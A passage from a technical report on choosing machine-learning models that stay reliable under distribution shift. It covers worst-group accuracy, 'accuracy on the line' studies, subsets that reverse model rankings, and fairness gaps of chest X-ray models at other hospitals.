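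Real attributes rarely split a group evenly. Suppose a fifth of a 133-image group, about 27 images, belongs to a harder subgroup, and the model's accuracy is 90% on the rest. If accuracy on the subgroup is 70%, the 20-point gap is about twice its standard error, so the developer would have a fair chance of noticing it. A 10-point gap would be 1.2 standard errors and easy to miss.

Crossing attributes shrinks groups fastest. Combining gender and the five extra CelebA attributes with hair colour makes 128 groups, and the 182 blond men in the validation set would be spread over 32 of them, averaging fewer than six per group. Taking one attribute at a time gives only 24 groups, which overlap and are much larger. In the invented car example, taking one attribute at a time would reveal that the new classifier scores zero on images with misleading objects. It would not isolate the images where both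 cues mislead, on which the original classifier also scores zero.

The choice of attribute matters as well as the number of groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out that the chosen subgroups may poorly capture the cause of a model's low performance. If a model relies on a mark left by one X-ray machine, dividing patients by age and sex produces more groups, but each contains images with and without the mark. When the relevant attribute has no labels, *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that defines the attribute with information from outside the dataset, but somebody must first suspect that the attribute matters.

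## Whether better models on validation data stay better after a shift

A developer choosing between models can accept a drop in WGA, even one as large as the 27 points on FMoW, if the models keep the same ranking. However, most experiments on whether the ranking stays the same compare average accuracy, and their results may not hold for WGA.

### A straight line across models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks. They tested each model on data like its training data and on shifted data. For many shifts, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line once the researchers had rescaled both with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. This converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is

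Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

If the slope a is positive, models with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy, however much accuracy they all lose under the shift. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2 are new test sets whose creators closely followed the method used to build the originals. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its score is F1 averaged over species.

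| ID data | OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, 2002–2013 | FMoW, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line relating ID to OOD performance, but not off it. On iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. When the candidates lie on two lines, a model on the lower line can have a higher ID score than a model on the upper line but do worse on the shifted data.

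Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Suppose two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the inputs of class y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now let the shift multiply the mean by α and the noise by γ, and also move the mean a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting these into the formula gives

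Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term, which is of order 1/√d, nearly vanishes and leaves a line with slope α/γ. This argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the relation can become highly nonlinear. A spurious correlation can have a similar effect without an adversary, because the shift changes a cue that the models rely on.

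### From average accuracy to the worst region

Miller and colleagues compared worst-region accuracy on FMoW with average ID accuracy, for models that scored at least 10% on the ID test set. R² was at least 0.98 on both the OOD validation and OOD test images. In another experiment, they varied hyperparameters, training length and the amount of data for three types of model. R² stayed above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy and above 0.99 for average accuracy.

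Average accuracy on the earlier images predicted well how the models would rank years later by accuracy in the worst region, which was generally Africa, though the other two kinds of prediction failed on this dataset.

But the result doesn't directly support selecting by validation WGA, because the ID score was average accuracy, not worst-region accuracy. The models also ranged from random forests on raw pixels to modern networks, and a wide range of scores makes a high R² easier to get. With an R² of 0.98, the typical distance from the line is 14% of the standard deviation of the OOD scores. If that standard deviation were 10 points, the typical distance would be 1.4 points. A model predicted to beat another by one point would then score lower than it about 31% of the time, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

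A linear trend in average accuracy also does not imply one in WGA in general. Suppose three models are tested on a set in which 95% of examples belong to a large group and 5% to a small one. Their accuracies are 80%, 85% and 90% on the large group, and 70%, 60% and 50% on the small one. Average accuracy rises from 79.5% to 83.75% to 88%, while WGA falls by 10 points at each step. If average ID accuracy rises in the same order, a plot of the averages shows an upward trend, but the model with the highest average accuracy has the lowest WGA.

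### Models that tie on validation

In Camelyon17, another *WILDS* dataset, even average accuracy has no precise linear relationship between ID and OOD data. The task is to detect tumours in patches, which are small images of lymph-node tissue. The training patches come from three hospitals and the OOD test patches from another. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) described this kind of problem as underspecification, meaning that the training and validation data do not determine which of several equally accurate models will work elsewhere.

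If the OOD accuracies of the tied models were spread evenly between 50% and 95%, a developer who picked one at random would, on average, get a model over 22 points less accurate than the best one. More validation patches from the same hospitals would not help the developer choose if the models' true accuracies there are equal.

Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the spread. R² was 0.40 for single runs and 0.39 when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model. It rose to 0.77 when they used an in-distribution validation set to decide when to stop training, but only to 0.46 when they used a separate out-of-distribution validation set. Strong data augmentation, which means training on heavily altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

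Part of the cause may be that the ID data are less varied than their size suggests. The 302,436 training patches and 33,560 ID test patches all come from the same 30 slides. The researchers imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the data with near-copies of a few images. Near-copies in the test set increased the OOD variation much more than near-copies in the training set. The standard errors given earlier for group accuracies assume independent examples, so they would be far too small for patches like these.

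Worst-group accuracy over the three training hospitals might separate some of the tied models. However, Miller and colleagues report only average accuracy on Camelyon17, and the test hospital is not one of the three.

### A curve under spurious correlation

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, looked at the order of models when group proportions change. They trained 500 models by ERM on each of six datasets. In the basic design, a majority subpopulation makes up 90% of the training data and a minority 10%, and each makes up half of the OOD test data. With majority accuracy M and minority accuracy m,

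ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m

OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m

Three of the datasets, including Waterbirds, contain a spurious correlation. In the other three, the minority is simply rare. When the researchers plotted m against M, the models lay along a curve they call a moon shape, which was far more pronounced on the datasets with a spurious correlation. On those datasets, minority accuracy falls as majority accuracy rises over part of the range, and beyond a turning point the two rise together.

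Suppose one model is one point more accurate than another on the majority and c points less accurate on the minority. By the formulas above, its ID accuracy is higher if c is less than 9, but its OOD accuracy is higher only if c is less than 1. If c is between 1 and 9, selecting by ID accuracy therefore picks the model with lower OOD accuracy. If both models are less accurate on the minority than on the majority, the selected model's WGA is also c points lower.

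The curve appeared across architectures, hyperparameters and training lengths, and also with group DRO and two other methods designed for distribution shift. The probit transform straightened it on the datasets without a spurious correlation but not on those with one. In a controlled test, models classified images as things that fly (birds and planes) or things on land (horses and cars), and the spurious attribute was whether the image showed a vehicle or an animal. Liang and colleagues held the training set at 10,000 images, with 5,000 in each class and 6,000 vehicles in total, and changed only how strongly the attribute was linked to the class. The relation became more curved as the link grew stronger.

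This is evidence against selecting by average accuracy, but not against selecting by WGA. Only the proportions change here, so true WGA still ranks the models correctly. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting subpopulation accuracies against each other when choosing a model. But each of their two subpopulations contains every class, so such a plot could still hide low accuracy in one combination of class and attribute.

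### Wrong labels and a reversed slope

Errors in the training labels can make the slope negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) corrupted a random share of the training labels in Coloured MNIST and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower OOD accuracy when there was more.

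The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of FMoW with a spurious link between region and label. They corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 pretrained networks. Among networks that had fitted every noisy label, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related. The relation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive among networks that had not completely fitted the noisy labels.

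The explanation is that the relevant features contradict a wrong label, so a model can fit it only by putting weight on irrelevant ones. Sanyal and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size, and gives a correctly classified example a score of at most C, where a score below zero would be wrong. The shift changes the irrelevant features, and on average it pushes them against the classifier's answer by at least γ per unit of weight. The score then falls by at least kτγ on average. Let σ measure the random variation of the shift in each feature. If kτγ is larger than C,

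probability of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − exp(−(kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²))

For example, with τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = σ = 1 and C = 5, the probability is at least 19% for 60 irrelevant features and at least 96% for 100. The classifier may lose no accuracy on ID data, where no shift acts on those features.

In simulations with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets raised ID accuracy with or without label noise. With label noise, they also lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to fit and used more irrelevant features to fit them.

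A 50% chance of corruption is extreme, and on FMoW the reversal disappeared when training stopped before the networks fit the training data completely. Both experiments measure overall accuracy rather than WGA. Validation WGA might have exposed the networks' reliance on colour or region if each group had combined a value of that attribute with a label, but the experiments did not test this.

Ordinary training can go wrong for reasons other than label noise. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) identifies two kinds of skew in the training data, one geometric and one statistical, that lead ERM to rely on spurious features even in easy tasks. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that when the set of models is more diverse, OOD performance does not always rise in a line with ID performance on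 some real datasets.

### Searching for examples that favour weaker models

A rising line over a whole test set can also hide examples on which the order of the models is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to search for them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect gives every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to minimise

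correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

Here S is the desired number of examples and λ is the penalty for missing it. The researchers calculate the correlation across models, using probit-transformed accuracies. The table shows the largest subsets for which they report a correlation of −0.3 or lower, with shares calculated from their counts.

| Dataset and task | OOD data | Models | Largest subset | Share of OOD data |
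|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any abnormal finding | Boston hospital | 1,800 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Different demographic category | 710 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, tumours | Hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects | Photographs from another collection | 4,200 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, tumours | Hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wild animals | Another camera location | 2,980 | 1,500 | 25% |
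| PACS, objects | Sketches | 2,804 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray models trained on images from four other collections. Over all 71,433 Boston images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.85. On the 55,000 selected images it was −0.46. (A plot in the same paper gives −0.60 for this subset.)

A dataset can show a strong positive trend even when 77% of its images show a negative one, because the remaining images can produce the whole upward trend if models differ greatly on them. Suppose that, from a weaker model to a stronger one, accuracy falls by 1 point on the selected 77% and rises by 5 points on the whole dataset. Accuracy on the other 23% must then rise by about 25 points.

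Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central chest cavity). They also found that the selected images differed significantly from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. The differences they give figures for are modest. For example, the label "Pleural Other" applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set.

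MIT EECS's news article about the study, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations alone don't support a claim that strong. If performance on ID data and on the subset were jointly normal with a correlation of −0.3, a model two standard deviations above the mean on ID data would on average be 0.6 standard deviations below the mean on the subset. That is around the 27th percentile, which is poor but not close to last.

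### Whether any search would succeed

Among tens of thousands of examples, some will favour the weaker models by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to tune the procedure and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. If the negative correlation were due only to chance, it should have disappeared in models that played no part in the selection.

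They also compared the selected images with random subsets and with the images that models misclassified most often. The table gives the correlations for chest X-rays.

| Number of images | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
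| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The trend stayed positive in random subsets, so dropping images does not by itself reverse it. Difficulty does not explain the result either, since the hardest images gave a correlation near zero or a much weaker negative one. In a stricter check, the researchers used each family of architectures for either selection or testing, but never both. The negative correlation changed in strength but remained. The search also found only a small subset of PACS, and it would have found a larger one if it could always succeed.

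These checks rule out chance in the choice of models, but not in the choice of images, because the researchers measured the final correlation on the same images they had selected. The result shows that similar new models will also rank in reverse order on these images, but not that a hospital could recognise the next such patient in advance, or that the ranking would reverse on a new sample of patients with the same recorded characteristics.

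A negative correlation may have causes other than spurious features. If an image has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which counts as an error. The comparison with the hardest images doesn't fully exclude this, because weaker models will sometimes give the same wrong answer as the label. Wrong labels can hardly explain 77% of a dataset, but they might explain much of a subset as small as the 250 sketches in PACS. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their main claim before publication. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the positive trend is "often" an artefact of pooling different examples, but in the conference version they wrote that it "can be" one.

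For a developer who selects by WGA, the experiment leaves a gap. The ID score was average accuracy, and the subsets are not groups with labels that a validation set could contain. They are not necessarily the examples with the lowest accuracy either. A model could have the highest WGA over age and sex in both hospitals and still do worse than its rivals on the selected X-rays. (Whether fairness gaps carry over between hospitals is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

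### Benchmarks on the line as tests of robustness

Salaudeen and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical analysis, by Salaudeen, Chiou and others (2025), that recommends prioritising benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Waterbirds can illustrate the reasoning. If 95% of the waterbirds in the test set were still on water, a model that relied on the background would do well on both training and test data. Relying on the background lowers test accuracy only if the background is misleading often enough in the test data. Models that rely on it more may then have higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy, so accuracy on the line would no longer hold.

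One response is that a correlation that still holds across the whole OOD set isn't spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss this view, citing 2022 work by Wenzel and others, and reply that a link between occupation and gender, for instance, might hold in both the training and test data because both reflect the same social bias. A model that used this link would score well on average but still harm the people who don't fit the pattern.

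The two positions concern different questions. If future data will resemble the OOD test set, a developer who cares about average accuracy can rely on the line, whatever its cause. But the line is weak evidence that models would keep their ranking under a shift that breaks the correlation, and it doesn't guarantee their ranking by worst-group accuracy even on the benchmark.

### Large pretrained models

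Pretraining on broad data can change which line a model follows. Miller and colleagues included two versions of CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned web images. Both had around 60% ID accuracy and lay well above the line for ordinary networks on several shifted versions of ImageNet. A developer who ranked CLIP and ordinary networks together by ID accuracy would have underestimated CLIP's accuracy on those shifted versions. Fine-tuning can remove this advantage. On FMoW, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate than networks trained from scratch but stayed on the same line.

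Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, without training them on the task, on the subsets they had found with OODSelect. For these models, ID accuracy correlated positively with accuracy on the subsets of every image dataset. The weakest correlation was 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for chest X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17.

The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The vision-language models were not trained specifically on the ID data, so the ID images and the selected images may be equally unfamiliar to them, or they may have trained on both, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, their training did not particularly favor learning the shortcuts in the ID data. The selected examples were also chosen to mislead a different kind of model. A search based on the vision-language models' own errors could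 find other subsets, but the researchers did not run one.

The CivilComments result shows that pretraining on text does not prevent a reversal in language models. All the models tested, from BERT to GPT-2, were pretrained, and the correlation was −0.96 on 25,000 selected comments, compared with 0.98 on the full OOD set. These models are small by 2026 standards, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether OOD datasets reveal known shortcuts in question-answering models by comparing results on these datasets with the models' reliance on specific spurious features. The datasets differed vastly in how well they estimated robustness to shortcuts, so two developers could rank the same language models differently because they chose different OOD datasets.

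## Chest X-ray models tested at other hospitals

A chest X-ray model can perform almost as well overall at a new hospital and still have a much larger difference in error rates between men and women there. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, measured how often overall performance and fairness gaps carry over between hospitals. (Yang and Zhang also led *Change is Hard*.)

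### Thousands of models from one hospital

They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of:

- four tasks, which were to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or "No Finding", meaning no sign of disease
- four attributes, which were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race
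- six training methods, which were ERM, resampling to equalise group sizes, group DRO, weight averaging and two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN, that try to remove information about the patient's group from the network's features
- 12 hyperparameter settings
- three random seeds.

The researchers used worst-group AUROC on the validation set, instead of the usual worst-group accuracy, to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. A group's AUROC compares only patients within that group. The researchers calculated each group's AUROC every 1,000 training steps and stopped training once the lowest had failed to improve in five checks.

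They measured fairness differently, as the gap between two groups in the rate of the more harmful error. For the three diseases, they used the false-negative rate, the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses. For "No Finding", they used the false-positive rate, the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. The age gap compares patients aged 80–100 with those aged 18–40, the race gap compares Black and White patients, and the combined gap compares Black women with White men.

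The OOD data came from five other collections: CheXpert from Stanford, NIH and SIIM from Bethesda, PadChest from Alicante and VinDr from Hanoi. They differ from the Boston data in many ways. For example, 3.4% of the Boston images show a pneumothorax, compared with 28.4% in SIIM and 0.3% in PadChest. Only CheXpert records race, so every OOD result on race uses the Stanford data.

### Overall performance and gaps

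On the Boston data, ERM models missed cardiomegaly at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping overall AUROC similar. A developer with only Boston data would therefore have had good reason to think the problem was solved.

Overall AUROC in Boston correlated strongly with overall AUROC on the OOD data for all 16 combinations of task and attribute. Salaudeen and colleagues measured a similar trend on chest X-rays before they searched for subsets that reverse it. The correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and on the OOD data was much less consistent. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations, positive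 but below 0.5 for three, and at least 0.5 for the other eight.

The −0.50 correlation is uncertain. Its P value of 0.0044 corresponds to about 30 independent models, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to −0.2. The Boston test set also has few relevant patients. It includes 5,027 images of Black women, of which about 75 would show pneumothorax, based on the 1.5% rate for that group in the preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). If a model misses 30% of those, the standard error of its false-negative rate is over 5 percentage points. Noise this large can hide a real relation between ID and OOD gaps, but it is less likely to explain five negative correlations.

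A gap in error rates may carry over less well than AUROC, partly because error rates depend on a threshold, the score above which the model assigns a label. Suppose the "No Finding" scores of all women rise by the same amount at a new hospital. The women's ranking and the AUROC among them stay the same, but the model now calls more of the ill women healthy because their scores cross the threshold. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that models with a strong internal AUROC lost up to 24% of specificity (the share of patients without a condition whom the model correctly clears) at outside sites.

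### Where a new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues split an OOD gap into the gap that already existed and the effect of the shift on each group. For false-positive rates (FPR) of women and men, this is

OOD gap = ID gap + (rise in FPR for women) − (rise in FPR for men)

They applied the formula to an ERM model trained to predict "No Finding" on CheXpert (Stanford) and tested on MIMIC-CXR (Boston). At Stanford, the gap in false-positive rate between the sexes was −0.1 points and not statistically significant. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, and the gap was 3.2 points. Nearly all of the OOD gap therefore came from the unequal effect of the shift, and making the Stanford gap exactly zero would have done almost nothing to reduce the gap in Boston.

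(The three terms add up to 3.0, not 3.2. They would match if the ID gap were +0.1, so one of the signs may be the wrong way round.)

The gap can stay the same even when performance on the worse group falls. If the false-positive rate had risen by 3.9 points for men too, the gap would have stayed negligible, but the model would have called more ill patients of both sexes healthy. Performance on the worse group would have fallen by as much as it actually did.

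### A gap can change while the worst group's level stays the same

With two groups, the gap in accuracy is the better group's accuracy minus WGA. It can therefore change because of the better group alone. Here is an invented case, with all figures in per cent or percentage points:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, validation | 80 | 82 | 2 | 80 |
| First model, test | 80 | 92 | 12 | 80 |
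| Second model, validation | 84 | 90 | 6 | 84 |
| Second model, test | 84 | 88 | 4 | 84 |

Validation worst-group accuracy (WGA) predicts test WGA for both models, but the validation gap does not predict the test gap. The first model has the smaller gap on validation but the larger one on test. Selecting the model with the smaller validation gap would also give a lower test WGA.

WGA can also change when the gap does not. If both groups lose 20 points, WGA falls by 20 and the gap stays the same. The correlations between ID and OOD gaps are therefore not evidence for or against a similar correlation in WGA. The strong correlations for overall AUROC are not direct evidence either, because they concern average performance.

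### Choosing the model that encodes least about the patient

If the smallest ID gap is a poor guide to the OOD gap, a developer needs another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight scores that can be computed from ID data alone. They first discarded models whose overall validation AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model. For each score, they then chose the remaining model with the best value and compared its OOD gap with the smallest OOD gap that an oracle could have found.

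Two of the scores measure how much the network's features reveal about the patient's group. To calculate them, the researchers froze the trained network and fitted a logistic regression to predict, for example, race from the features. The better it predicts, the more demographic information the network encodes. A network can encode this information without using it to predict disease, but the two seem to be related. On the Boston data, models that encoded more had larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex to 0.82 for "No Finding" and age.

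The comparison covered 42 settings, with 16 from CheXpert (four tasks and four attributes), eight each from NIH, PadChest and VinDr, which lack race labels, and two from SIIM, which has pneumothorax as its only task. On average, the models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller out-of-distribution gaps than the models with the smallest in-distribution gaps. A second comparison used the model with the smallest in-distribution gap from each training method. Among these, the model trained with DANN, which removes demographic information during training, came closest to the oracle.

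The P value for the first comparison, 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With 42 results for each score, the rank test that the researchers used can't give a P value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if every result for one score is better than every result for the other. They must have applied the test to their 1,000 bootstrap samples instead, and drawing more samples would have made the P value smaller without adding any new data. The 42 settings also overlap heavily, because they share hospitals, patients and models. The direction of the result is plausible, but it needs to be tested on hospitals outside these six datasets.

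The researchers judged every selected model by its gap, so the comparison does not show which score would give the highest WGA or worst-group AUROC at a new hospital. A model could encode little about its patients and have a small gap, yet still do worse than another model in every group.

### Worst-group AUROC at another hospital

*MEDFAIR*, an earlier benchmark, reports figures for the worst group itself. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained over 7,000 models with 11 methods on ten medical imaging datasets. For the OOD tests, they trained X-ray models to predict "No Finding" on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, and vice versa. They also ran OOD tests with brain scans from two types of MRI scanner.

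They selected hyperparameters by what they call minimax Pareto selection. This discards any model that does no better than another in any group and worse in at least one, then picks the remaining model with the highest worst-group AUROC on validation data. It differs from selecting by worst-group AUROC alone only in how it breaks ties.

For ERM, they compared this rule with selection by overall performance on ID data. Across 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, the minimax rule had a significantly better average rank for worst-group AUROC. But on the six chest X-ray combinations, it added only 0.1 to 0.6 points. The largest gains and losses, of 5 points or more, were mostly on datasets with a few hundred scans, so noise is a likely cause.

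The table shows how the X-ray models performed at other hospitals. The middle columns give the worst-group AUROC of ERM in per cent. The last two columns give correlations between ID and OOD figures across the 11 methods, calculated from the published averages over three runs.

| Training and test hospital | Attribute | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | Correlation, worst-group AUROC | Correlation, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
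| CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 88.1 | 81.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | Race | 87.8 | 81.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | Age | 78.4 | 76.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | Sex | 85.6 | 85.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | Race | 85.5 | 85.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | Age | 81.1 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ERM models trained at Stanford lost over 6 points of worst-group accuracy in Boston for sex and race, while those trained in Boston lost none at Stanford. A developer with data from only one of these hospitals could not have known whether worst-group accuracy would drop at the other.

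For sex and race, the ranking of methods by worst-group AUROC carried over fairly well in both directions, but the ranking by gap carried over in only one of four cases. The first row is a real example of the contrast in the invented table. Methods with a higher worst-group AUROC at Stanford tended to have a higher one in Boston, but a small gap between the sexes at Stanford did not predict a small gap in Boston.

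The results for age groups are harder to interpret. Four methods had a worst-group AUROC of 55–61% at Stanford but 72–75% in Boston, and models rarely improve that much at an unfamiliar hospital. Noise in the under-20 group may have distorted the Stanford figures, because those patients make up only 0.8% of the CheXpert images, or about 180 in the test set.

SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps, had the highest ID worst-group AUROC in all six X-ray comparisons. It also had the highest OOD worst-group AUROC in five of them and was 0.1 points behind the best method in the sixth. On the brain scans, choosing the method with the highest ID worst-group AUROC would have given the best OOD result for age, but a result 3.1 points below the best for sex.

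This is encouraging for selecting methods by worst-group performance, but the test was easy because SWAD was ahead in every X-ray comparison. A clear winner is more likely to stay ahead than one of several near-equals. Excluding SWAD and the weakest method, SAM, lowers the correlation from 0.7 to 0.4 for groups defined by sex when models trained on MIMIC-CXR are tested on CheXpert. The ID figures also come from test data, whereas a developer would select on validation data, where the winning score is inflated. Zong and colleagues found no method significantly better than ERM, either ID or OOD. Group DRO had the lowest average rank of all 11 methods for OOD worst-group AUROC.

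Selecting the method with the smallest gap between racial groups on MIMIC-CXR would have led to a poor choice. SAM had the smallest gap, 0.1 points, but also the lowest worst-group AUROC of the 11 methods. At Stanford, its worst-group AUROC was 83.6%, over 3 points below SWAD's.

### When the best possible model has a gap

A gap can also exist because the task is harder for one group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyse a model that predicts the true probability of disease for every input, so no other model using the same inputs can do better. They show that even this model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups' data differ.

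Suppose the best possible model is right on 95% of clear X-rays and 60% of ambiguous ones. If 90% of the images in group 1 are clear and 60% in group 2, the model's accuracy is 91.5% in group 1 and 81% in group 2. This 10.5-point gap comes from the different shares of clear images, not from a fault in the model. If 80% of group 2's images are clear at a new hospital, perhaps because its patients arrive at a different stage of illness, the same model's accuracy in that group rises to 88% and the gap shrinks to 3.5 points.

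Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four basic ways in which groups can differ:

- Under covariate shift, the groups have different mixes of inputs, but the same input implies the same risk of disease in each. The example above is of this kind.
- Under outcome shift, the same input implies a different risk, because something the model can't observe differs between groups.
- Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
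- Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common but looks different.

The kind of difference between the groups determines which measures should be equal. Under label shift, any model that does not use the patient's group as an input has the same false-negative and false-positive rates in both groups, but its accuracy can still differ between them. For example, a model that misses 20% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones is right on 85% of patients in a group where half are ill, and on 89% in a group where 10% are ill. Under the other three kinds of difference, even the best model may have unequal error rates, so a gap like the one Yang and colleagues measured may remain.

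Pfohl and colleagues suggest controlling for such differences by reweighting the test data so that the groups have the same mix of inputs. If the model then performs equally well on each group, the original gap came from the difference in mix. Yang and colleagues tried a related check on the Boston data, where 64% of patients aged 18–40 but 23% of those aged 80–100 have the label "No Finding". They balanced the test set so that every combination of age and race had the same share of images and the same disease rate. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained. Differences in disease rates therefore did not fully explain the gaps, and those that remained could still reflect either harder images or a worse model for some patients.

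A small gap between groups also doesn't show that a model is sound. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group and the labels repeat their mistakes, a model can match the labels equally well in all groups and still miss the disease more often in that group. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. Worst-group accuracy has the same weakness because it also measures agreement with the labels.

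When one group is harder to classify than another, selecting the model with the smallest accuracy gap between groups can favour a worse model. In the example with clear and ambiguous X-rays, the highest accuracy any model can reach in group 2 is 81%. A model with 91.5% in group 1 and 81% in group 2 has the same WGA as one with 81% in both. Selecting by the gap would favour the second model, although it is worse for group 1 and no better for group 2.

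## Other ways to use validation data to choose a model

Validation WGA only measures accuracy on the groups and images in the validation set, so researchers have proposed other scores for choosing a model. This report has already mentioned three: worst-class accuracy, the mean of the three lowest group accuracies, and how little a network's features reveal about the patient. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) reports test WGA on Waterbirds and CelebA but selects models by balanced accuracy plus class-averaged F1, which requires no group labels.

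The table lists five further approaches. "Target" means the data on which the developer will use the model.

| Basis for the choice | What it needs | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the worst subpopulation above a chosen size | Labelled validation data with recorded attributes | A weak group that nobody defined |
| Accuracy on a domain left out of training | Labelled data from several domains, extra training runs | Settings that suit only the training domains |
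| Accuracy estimated without labels | Unlabelled target data | Validation data that differ from the target |
| Properties of the trained network | Training data | Validation scores that rank models wrongly |
| Accuracy on a labelled target sample | Labelled target data | Any of these, within sampling error |

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

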